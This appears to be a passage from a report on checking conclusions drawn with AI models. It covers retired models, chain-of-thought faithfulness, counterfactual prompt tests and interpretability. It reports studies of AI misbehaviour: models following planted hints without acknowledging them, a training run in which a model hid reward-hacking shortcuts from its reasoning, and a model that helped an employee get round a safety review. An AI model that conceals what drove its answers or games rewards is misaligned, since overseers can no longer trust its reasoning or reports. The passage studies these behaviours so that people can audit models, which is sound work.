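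Differences between snapshots can be much larger. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test that asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Scores changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the first version of this study had used only prime numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost any number prime and the June version called almost any number composite, so neither was working out the answer. A challenger who reran the prompts from a March record on the June version could have seen nearly every answer reversed, even though the record was accurate and the model had not become worse at mathematics.

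### Trying to repeat published studies

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tested how much published work other people could repeat. They started with articles from ICSE, a leading software-engineering conference. Few had usable code, so the team added articles from a second conference, ASE, choosing those that had earned a badge for sharing research materials.

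| Stage | Articles |
|---|---|
| All ICSE 2024 articles searched | 425 |
| Matched keywords such as "LLM" or "GPT" | 109 |
| Reported relevant experiments with language models | 78 |
| Total after adding seven ASE 2024 articles | 85 |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
| Seemed to share complete code and data | 18 |
| Had code complete enough to run | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

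The team repeated experiments from each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until the cost reached about $500. They judged a published figure likely to be reproducible if it fell within the range covering 95% of their own results.

Three studies mostly or completely failed this test. One had used GPT-4 to translate programs between programming languages and reported that 79.9% of the translations from Python worked. In the re-runs, about 46% to 55% worked. The original researchers had not said which snapshot of GPT-4 they used, so Angermeir's team chose one from June 2023. The team also had to assemble the software for running the translated programs. The drop could have come from a different model, different software or a problem in the original study, and the team had no way to tell which.

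One of the two partial successes was less impressive than it sounds. The original study used GPT-3.5 to look for security flaws in code, and about two-thirds of its published figures fell within the team's range, but that range was sometimes very wide. In one set-up, the precision (the share of flagged programs that had a flaw) varied from 50% to 82% across 30 runs, so most plausible figures would have passed. The result for the other study, which used a model to parse software logs, was more convincing. Of its 32 figures, 25 fell within narrow ranges and the rest were close.

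Most failures had causes other than OpenAI withdrawing a model. Of the 85 articles, 35 shared no code or data, and another 15 shared too little for anyone to use. Eight identified the model only as something like "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Many of the 18 articles that looked complete had several problems at once. Six lacked necessary files, six had problems with the versions of other software they needed, five had errors in their code, four had incomplete instructions, and five relied on models that OpenAI had withdrawn.

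Angermeir and colleagues could fix some of the software problems by installing older versions or repairing the code, but they could do nothing about the withdrawn models. To stay independent, they did not ask the original researchers for help, so the results may understate what a challenger could recover with those researchers' cooperation.

The badges were poor predictors of which studies would run. About half of the articles with a badge for reusable materials failed to meet its requirements a year later. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) examined 640 papers and similarly concluded that a badge often showed that the researchers had shared something, but didn't guarantee that the code would run.

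### How much research depends on withdrawn models

Many more studies will become impossible to rerun as providers retire models. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the AI models used in 74,029 papers on language processing. About 20,600 papers used a closed model, meaning one whose weights are secret, from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Only 14% of the mentions of these models gave an exact snapshot. 34% of the papers used at least one model that its provider had shut down by June 2026. In 1,348 papers, all of the closed models from these companies had been shut down.

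The count includes papers that used a withdrawn model for only one comparison among many, so it doesn't mean that a third of the conclusions have lost their support. Angermeir's team ran only five of the 85 studies in the earlier software-engineering work, so Dong and colleagues also overstate that result when they write that none of the 85 could be fully reproduced.

Medical papers take so long to publish that the models they used are sometimes retired first. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In about 42% of the mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. Of 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

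Both counts are already too low. Dong's team found GPT-4 in more than 6,500 papers and would still have counted it as available in June, but Wolfrath and colleagues list its retirement date as 23 October 2026. Wolfrath and colleagues treated GPT-4o as having no retirement date, but OpenAI has since announced one.

Models with open weights can also disappear from the service that hosts them. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) asked models on one such service to pick out the rules and conditions in a set of prompts between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When Sarkar tried all fifteen models named in the study again on 17 August, ten were no longer available. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and a powerful enough computer could still run it, but Sarkar had no way to confirm that the service had used those exact weights.

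### What providers promise

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model on its own platforms. It gave 61 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and retired the model on 30 November 2026, about 14 months after the date in the model's name. Amazon and Google set their own dates for some of the Claude models they host, so someone challenging a conclusion may be able to find a model there after Anthropic has retired it.

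OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Specialised versions get three months, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months later, on 14 January 2027. It gave no reason in the notice for the shorter period.

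That date could matter to Shell because Kaurov did his search with GPT-4o. If CLF hands over the prompts on its deadline of 18 December, Shell will have less than four weeks to rerun them through OpenAI's API. Kaurov used the model through Azure, where the dates may differ.

Anthropic's API returns an error for requests to retired Claude models. Google permanently deactivates its retired models, and requests to them typically fail too. A challenger who gets an error can at least tell that the old model is gone. But according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced on 1 December 2026 that it would use "automatic routing" for some models it plans to retire, including Gemini 2.5. If this means that a newer model will handle requests for Gemini 2.5, a challenger could wrongly believe they had rerun the original model.

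Other parts of a record can become unusable while the model is still available. From its API version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic rejects any request that sets a temperature. To repeat an older request with its recorded temperature, a challenger has to use an earlier API version and a model that still accepts the setting. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the end date for a feature that let developers store prompts on its servers and refer to them by ID. If a company logged only the ID and nobody copied the prompt in time, a challenger may never find out what the prompt was.

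Anthropic has made the clearest promise about keeping old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, it promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to let anyone use them, explaining that the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in line with their number, but it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. OpenAI's page on retirements makes no commitment to preserve weights, but developers can ask the company's sales team about paying for dedicated capacity, which in some cases can keep a model running for them after its shutdown date.

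### What others can check without the model

In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a program ten times to make a simulated cheetah run, using a different random seed each time. They split the ten training runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a reader could have taken them for the results of two different methods. A researcher who reported only five favourable runs could have claimed an improvement that didn't exist, even with a perfect record of those five.

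In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist that asked researchers for details such as how many times they had run an experiment, which settings they had tried and how much the results varied. The conference also encouraged them to share their code. The proportion of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to nearly three-quarters in 2019. This let other people examine the code behind more papers, though a completed checklist could not show that a result was right.

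Reading shared code can reveal a mistake that re-running it would only repeat. Kapoor and Narayanan examined four studies claiming that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than older statistical methods. They found data leakage, which happens when training gives a model information it shouldn't have when it is tested. In one study, researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Anyone who ran the published code would have got the same score. Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors by examining the code and data. When they corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage largely disappeared.

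Sarkar's study shows that saved outputs can serve the same purpose when the models are gone. Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs and could reanalyse them without calling any model. Some prompts had been measured more than once, and two rules for combining the measurements were reasonable. Switching rules changed the results for four of the eight ranked models and moved the study's main figure by seven percentage points. Sarkar also compared the outputs with the rules marked in the original prompts. About one in five items that the models had labelled as copied matched no marked rule.

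An earlier version of the study had reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the study's software stopped waiting after 60 seconds and recorded a slow answer as a connection failure. This was the most likely explanation, since many newer models reason at length before answering. But Sarkar couldn't confirm it from the saved outputs or test it on the original models, which the service had retired, and so withdrew the earlier claim.

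The pump analyst's record would have similar uses if her provider withdrew the assistant. A challenger with all 400 prompts and outputs could still count the labels, compare each reason with its email and notice what is wrong with the answer for email 212. They could no longer measure how often the assistant would have given email 212 the same label, or change a word in the email to see whether the label changes.

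### Ways to keep a model testable

There are several ways to prepare for a model's retirement or cope with it afterwards. They let a challenger do quite different things.

| Remedy | What a challenger can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model with open weights | Run the same model and measure its probabilities | Someone has to choose it before the work starts |
| Preserved weights at the provider | Ask the provider to restore access | The provider can refuse |
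| Escrow or researcher access | Have someone run approved tests on the old model | It needs the provider's agreement, and money |
| A successor model as a stand-in | See whether another model supports the conclusion | It may behave differently from the original |
| Archived raw outputs | Check the analysis and look for errors | It allows no new runs |

Open-weight models are the most useful to a challenger. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use them whenever possible, to note where and when they downloaded the model, and to keep a copy if they can. A challenger without powerful computers may be able to use a shared service such as the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States, which gives researchers free access to the internal workings of widely used open models. But an open model may not be good enough for the task. An analyst might reasonably prefer a closed model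 that misses fewer important emails, even if it is harder to audit later.

Preserved weights are necessary for reviving a closed model but may not be enough. If Anthropic restored an old Claude model for a court, it would also need the system prompt, retrieved documents and settings from the original conversation. The old serving software might matter as well, since small numerical differences can change an answer.

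In an escrow arrangement, a trusted third party would hold a copy of the weights and run tests when a court or journal approved them. The challenger wouldn't have to take the provider's word for the results. But the provider would be taking a serious risk, because someone could steal the valuable model from the third party. It would be safer for the provider to keep the weights and let an independent expert supervise the tests on the provider's computers. Either arrangement would be expensive, so it would probably make sense only for important disputes.

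A successor model is much easier to get, and providers usually recommend one. A successor can help check the conclusion. If the challenger gives the 400 pump emails to a newer assistant and it labels email 212 relevant, they can read that email and see that it matters. But the new label wouldn't show why the old assistant rejected the email, or how often it would have done so on repeated runs.

Angermeir and colleagues repeated a study which had found that adding certain automatically generated facts about a program to the prompt helped models summarise it. OpenAI had withdrawn two of the study's three models, so the team used the remaining one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, possibly in a newer version. The extra facts still helped slightly with Java programs, but made summaries of Python and PHP programs worse. A challenger who had only the new results might wrongly conclude that the technique had never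 worked.

Archiving outputs is the easiest remedy and the only one that a user can arrange alone with any model. It also preserves what the original model produced, which a later run may not reproduce. Users have little reason to leave outputs out of the record unless they contain confidential information that the user is not allowed to keep.

### Studies that only claim to describe one moment

Some researchers would reply that they never meant their results to be repeatable. A study might report only that a particular chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in May 2026. If the chatbot did give that advice, the finding remains true after the provider fixes or withdraws the model, and it may have been useful because people were using that chatbot at the time.

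This is a fair defence of some work. Michaelov and colleagues, who are generally critical of using closed models in research, accept their use to show that a system can do something at least once, to produce answers that people can verify separately, such as mathematical proofs, and to study the effects of products that the public is using. The three Copilot answers in *Matter of Weber* are a good example of an observation made at a particular time. Readers can accept that Judge Schopf once got $949,070.97 from Copilot without anyone getting that figure again.

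The defence works only if the researchers keep their claims equally narrow. They still need saved outputs and dates to show that the events happened, and they can't assume that the next version will behave the same way. A single bad answer also doesn't show how common such answers were, even at the time.

The pump analyst cannot use this defence, because she concluded that nobody at the company knew about the leak before April, and how her assistant behaved in September is not enough to support that. She could use it if she had claimed only that the assistant labelled 31 emails relevant in September.

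## Testing what caused the answer

Suppose the provider still runs the pump analyst's assistant, and a challenger has the full context for email 212, the model's reasoning and access to the same snapshot. The challenger can look for what led the assistant to answer "Not relevant". The saved reasoning reads: "The sender wants to move a lunch. The pump people only explain the clash. This is scheduling." Whether the challenger should believe this reasoning depends on its faithfulness, which is how closely stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

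### Planting a cause

Nobody can look up the true cause of an ordinary answer, so researchers introduce a known one. The usual method, often called a hint experiment, has four steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and save its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the option in the hint.
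4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

If the model switches to C and its reasoning discusses only chemistry, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models followed planted cues without mentioning them. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested for the same behavior in models trained to reason at length. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

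Young then ran the experiment on twelve open-weight models from nine developers, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the option in the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a weak predictor of the rate, with two 32-billion-parameter models scoring 56.3% and 81.0%.

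The kind of hint mattered too. The table leaves out a sixth kind, which reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. The last column gives results from a second method, which judged the same cases by keyword search and sent only the unclear ones to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
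| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags list this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two columns differ so much partly because they measure different things. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude judged whether the reasoning relied on the professor's view. A response that mentioned the professor in one line and then argued from chemistry for a page could count in the first column but not the second. For the same reason, comparing rates from different studies requires checking how each one counted. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier 39%, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient, and the hosted model may have changed.

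Another weakness in the design is that Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, at temperature zero. Hosted models can give different answers even at that setting, so the hint may not have caused some of the switches. In those cases, reasoning that didn't mention the hint would have been accurate. Repeated runs would have shown how often answers switched by chance.

The experiments still support treating a mention in the reasoning as stronger evidence than an omission. If the reasoning for email 212 mentions the lunch, the challenger has some evidence that the lunch played a part, but its failure to mention a saved preference about scheduling emails is much weaker evidence that the preference played no part.

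The visible answer is even less informative than the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where the model gave the hinted answer, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. None of the 819 hinted answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b contained a matching word, though the reasoning did in 93% of those cases. Some of the matches in the reasoning are probably accidental, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation". Even so, an analyst who kept only the visible answers would have lost most of the available signs that a hint had influenced the model.

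### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can make a model's reasoning less informative without anyone intending it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

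In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading the reasoning would have mistakenly thought the penalty was working.

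If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those with some mention fell only from 89 to 80. The model mostly added shortcuts it didn't mention, and it used fewer telltale words overall.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so it doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning has this fault. Google cites the affected run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

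Removing such penalties may not be enough. In some of Anthropic's 2025 experiments, training rewarded models for using hints. According to Young, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A challenger can't tell from a transcript how the model was trained, and a fluent, orderly explanation can still leave out a shortcut the model used.

### When the model needs its reasoning

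A model can follow a hint that the answer is C without writing anything down, so it is perhaps not very surprising when its reasoning doesn't mention the hint. But if the model can't do a calculation with twelve dependent steps in one go, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a reader can see those results too.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made a similar argument in 2025. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's position as being that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Young reads METR as also arguing that reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful. The 55.4% of cases in which only the reasoning contained words about the hint give some support to this second claim.

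Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models depend on what they have written. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined it.

Google's Gemma 2 9B carried the error through to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic problems, compared with 22.3% on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The model's ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it relied more on its written steps where it was less accurate.

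These three figures mix the effects of task difficulty and kind of error, because Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the arithmetic problems and inserted misleading statements in the others. When they ran the missing combinations, misleading statements in the school arithmetic carried through to the answer only 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in harder, multi-step arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Task difficulty therefore mattered far more than the kind of error. Human annotators reclassified 40% of one group of BIG-Bench Hard cases, judging that the model had ignored the inserted error, so the 40.9% may be too high.

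The models in this study were small (seven to nine billion parameters), and tasks that were hard for them may be trivial for the best models of late 2026. The one that had learned from a stronger reasoning model carried fewer errors through to its answers. The test can show that an answer depends on the written steps, but it can't rule out that something unwritten also affected the answer.

Jia and Mu are pessimistic about monitoring a model while it works, because its reasoning is not very informative on easy tasks, and on hard ones an error may reach the answer before anyone can step in. Someone who challenges a conclusion months later doesn't need to step in, so the reasoning on hard tasks can still help them. In *Matter of Weber*, for example, Copilot may have counted the whole of 2021 instead of only January. If it had needed to work through the returns year by year, and the court had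 kept that working, the extra eleven months would probably have been visible. Labelling a two-sentence email is an easier task, and a model may well reach its label without relying on the reasoning it writes.

### Which steps mattered

A long chain of thought can contain hundreds of steps, and a challenger would like to know which ones made a difference. Du and colleagues measured this by resampling. They cut the reasoning off after a given step, had the model finish it 50 times and counted how many of the endings reached the original answer. Then they compared the result with the same measurement taken one step earlier. The effect of step $t$ is

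$$A_t = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,t) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,t-1)$$

In one geometry problem, two steps looked almost the same. In both, the model suggested it might have made a mistake and went back to check. The earlier check did not change the probability of the final answer. The later one found a sign error in the position of a point and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

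Steps like that are rare. When a small Qwen model answered maths problems, only about 1.8% of steps clearly moved the probability by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues then asked other language models to find these steps by reading the text. The best, with 27 billion parameters, did better than chance, but its score was about a ninth of the highest that noise in the measurements would allow.

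Training the readers for the task helped, mainly with wrong answers. For wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps that the stronger trained readers ranked in the top 0.5% had mattered, close to the ceiling of about 61%. For correct answers, only 8% to 16% had mattered, against a ceiling of 72%. The wrong answers may have been easier because the model often produced the error in the last step.

Du and colleagues did not test human readers, and stronger models might do better than theirs. But the larger models they trained as readers hardly did better than the smaller ones, which suggests that much of the information isn't in the text. A lawyer who points to a line in a transcript as the place where "the AI realised" something is probably guessing.

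A low score doesn't mean a step is unnecessary either. If a model would always work out a certain subtotal, writing it down doesn't change any probabilities, even though the answer depends on the subtotal.

Du and colleagues also combined resampling with a hint. They gave the Qwen model stories in which readers had overwhelmingly judged the author to be in the wrong, and asked for its verdict. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that mattered. When the prompt included a hint that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained such a step. In the rest, no single step had much effect, not even one that mentioned the hint. A chain of thought can therefore pass the hint experiment and still have had little effect on the answer.

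### Changing the prompt

A counterfactual test is a more direct way to look for a cause. The challenger changes one part of the input, runs the model repeatedly and sees whether the answers change. This doesn't require seeing or trusting the model's reasoning.

With the original email 212, the assistant answered "Not relevant" in 13 of 20 re-runs. Suppose the challenger deletes the sentence "Can we move Thursday's lunch?" and keeps everything else the same. The assistant now answers "Not relevant" in 5 of 20 runs. The share has fallen from 65% to 25%, a difference of 40 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is

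$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_2)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n}+\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n}}$$

With $\hat p_1=0.65$, $\hat p_2=0.25$ and $n=20$, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 to 68 points. The challenger can be fairly confident that the sentence makes "Not relevant" more likely under these conditions, but the effect could be modest or very large. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side would take about 160 runs of each version.

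The result doesn't show which feature of the sentence mattered. Deleting it removed the word "lunch", but also made the email shorter and moved the pump people to the front. Further edits can separate these explanations. The challenger could change "lunch" to "inspection", or replace the whole sentence with one of the same length about a broken printer. If the printer version gets "Not relevant" as often as the original, then mentioning lunch has no special effect, and the assistant may tend to miss the pump whenever an email opens with another topic. The challenger can test that on other emails.

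*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automates this kind of investigation. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. One AI model looks for unexpected behaviour. An agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to find out what causes it, and another model reviews the evidence. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

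In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short script for generating random numbers, which contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`. Despite those input names, `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also produced the error, while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. These edits are convincing evidence that the names caused the error.

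Some causes were harder to guess. In one conversation, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. In another, a model was willing to help an employee get round a safety review, and CHIVE traced this to a line in the system prompt that told the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". Someone with only the basic record could not have tested this by removing the line, because they would not have known it existed.

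Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured changes as facts but not the explanations built on them, many of which they expect to be partly wrong or incomplete. They also filtered out edits that changed several things at once, and behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a heroine's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. For their test questions, they counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. They would not have used the 40-point drop for email 212 because it falls between these thresholds.

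Trying many edits raises the risk of a false discovery. If an edit makes no difference and the true rate is 65%, two sets of 20 runs will differ by eight or more a little over 1% of the time. A challenger who tries 15 useless edits has up to about a one-in-five chance of seeing at least one gap that large. Relying on that gap alone would be much like an analyst repeating a question until she likes the answer, so the challenger should repeat the most promising edit with fresh runs and report all the edits they tried.

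Running the edited prompt 20 times gives better evidence than asking the assistant whether it would have answered differently without the lunch sentence, though asking is easier. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer this sort of question about themselves, and the models improved a good deal. But a model trained on data about another model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own, so there was no sign that a model had special knowledge of its own answers. Other researchers have found some sign of it in hint experiments, so the question is still open.

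### The one run in the record

The counterfactual test measures how often the assistant gives each answer, but the analyst's record contains only one run. Without the lunch sentence, the assistant still answered "Not relevant" in 5 of 20 runs, so the run she saved might have ended that way without it too.

It is possible to set limits on how likely that is. Imagine 100 pairs of runs, where the software uses the same random numbers for the original email and the shortened one. If the observed shares are exactly right, 65 of the original runs and 25 of the shortened ones end in "Not relevant". So at most 25 of those 65 would have ended the same way without the sentence, and at least 40 would have changed. Given that the recorded answer was "Not relevant", the chance that it depended on the sentence is at least

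$$\frac{0.65-0.25}{0.65}\approx 0.62$$

It could also be 100%, because the 25 might all belong to pairs in which the original email got a different label. Even a million runs would not narrow this range, since they would only confirm the 65% and the 25%. With only 20 runs of each version, the lower limit is also uncertain. It would be about 18% if the true difference were 12 points.

Someone with the model's weights and the original seed could go further by rerunning the model with the same random numbers but without the sentence. The basic record doesn't include the seed. Even with it, the result would partly depend on how the software turns random numbers into tokens, because two methods can produce the same probabilities but match the same original output with different outputs once the sentence is removed.

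The challenger can also hold more of the recorded run fixed by resampling from partway through its reasoning. Suppose "Not relevant" follows in 65% of runs from the prompt alone, in 70% after "The sender wants to move a lunch", and in 98% after "The pump people only explain the clash". Then the answer in the recorded run was nearly settled once the model wrote the second sentence. Fresh runs from the prompt, however many, could not have shown this about the recorded run. But the model might easily have written a different second sentence, and the resampling doesn't explain why it wrote this one.

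In 2025, Bogdan and colleagues proposed a related measure that compares the recorded step with runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place. This comes closer to testing whether the step was necessary. Du and colleagues point out that the measure becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same thing, because that leaves hardly any different runs to compare.

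Many challengers won't need to determine what caused the answer in a single run. The analyst's conclusion rests on 369 rejected emails, and proof that the model tends to miss passing mentions of the pump is a reason to reread all of them. The single run matters more when someone has to decide who is responsible for one mistake, for instance whether a user's instruction or a provider's hidden one led to a harmful answer. An honest expert may then be able to testify only that the instruction made the answer much more likely.

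### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs. Because these numbers produce the answer, they may be a reasonable place to look for its cause.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into a list of active concepts. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials, Claude could also consult one of the tools up to five times.

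None of the tools made the predictor more accurate. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus, and after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings. The tools changed individual predictions, but misled the predictor about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. When the feature did cause the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described that causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

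The same kinds of tool had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide a secret word or objective. In those tests, the tools could detect a concept that did not belong in the conversation. With email 212, everything likely to matter is already in the prompt, so the challenger would learn nothing new from finding "lunch" among the active concepts. On this evidence, activation-reading tools may be more useful for investigating whether a model has been secretly trained to favour a particular supplier than for explaining why it misread an email.

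The test was also narrow. The tools could only read activations, not alter them, and in every case editing the prompt gave a clear result, so a challenger could do that instead. The tools would be more useful where editing the prompt can't answer the question, such as whether a model behaved differently because it classified the prompt as a test. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result mainly as a bad sign for those harder cases.

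A signal inside the model can also accompany a behaviour without causing it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and detectors that pick it up as the model runs. These could help a challenger find suspicious answers among thousands. To show that the signal caused any of those answers, someone would have to change the signal and see whether the answer changed. Jia and Mu, for example, could predict from Gemma's activations, well above chance, whether the model would carry an inserted error forward. But when they pushed the activations in the corresponding direction, the behaviour mostly stayed the same. Pushing in eight directions at once changed about a quarter of the cases in which the model had carried the error forward.

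Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had more success with an intervention. They ran five open models on each question twice, once answering directly and once after reasoning, and used a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts active at the answer in both. Then they removed the shared concepts from the direct run and measured the fall in the probability of the answer:

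$$\Delta p = P(\hat y \mid r) - P(\hat y \mid r')$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's answer, $r$ is its internal state and $r'$ is that state without the shared concepts. Removing the shared concepts lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing the same number of other active concepts, which had almost no effect, so the shared concepts did support the answer.

Counting the shared concepts would not have shown this. About 54% of the cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected if overlap and effect were unrelated. Some concepts that mattered never appeared in the written reasoning, so a challenger could not have found them by reading it.

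Wang and colleagues studied only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so their results don't cover cases where reasoning changed the answer. Their method also requires the model's weights, so only the provider could use it on a closed model. Anyone who can still send the assistant a prompt can instead delete a sentence from it, rerun it several times, and count how often each answer appears.

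## Finding the decisive step in an agent's log

In the pump example, the challenger could look for a cause by deleting a sentence from one short email. An agent's run may have hundreds of steps, each adding to the context for the next, so a challenger first has to work out which step to change.

Suppose the pump company had given its emails to a team of agents and asked whether anyone there knew about the leak before April. The trajectory might look like this.

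| Step | Agent | Logged action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for emails about the pump leak from before April |
| 2 | Searcher | Searches for emails containing both "pump" and "leak", and finds nine |
| 3 | Reader | Reads the nine emails and reports that they all concern a different pump |
| 4 | Checker | Repeats the search, gets the same nine emails and approves the result |
| 5 | Writer | Concludes that nobody at the company knew about the leak |

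Suppose also that this conclusion is wrong, and that the agents would have reached the right one if they had read email 212. That email mentions "the pump people" and "the seals" but not the word "leak", so the search at step 2 missed it.

The decisive step in a failed run is the earliest error without which the run would have ended differently. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, put this into symbols. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the trajectory $\tau$ ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the trajectory that results from replacing agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ with a correct action. The mistake is decisive if

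$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest is the decisive one. In the example, a search for "pump" alone would have found email 212. If the reader had then noticed the remark about the seals, the conclusion would have changed, so step 2 is decisive. A better check at step 4 could also have corrected the conclusion, but step 4 came later.

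The formula treats the corrected run as having one definite outcome. The reader might still have overlooked email 212, as the assistant did in 13 of 20 re-runs. Correcting the search would then change the conclusion only about a third of the time. The challenger would have to decide how large a change in probability makes a step decisive.

The definition also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues describe the later actions as "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means correcting every later mistake too, fixing the first mistake in a log would always lead to success, even if that mistake was harmless. The definition is useful only if the later agents act as they normally would.

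### How often models find the right step

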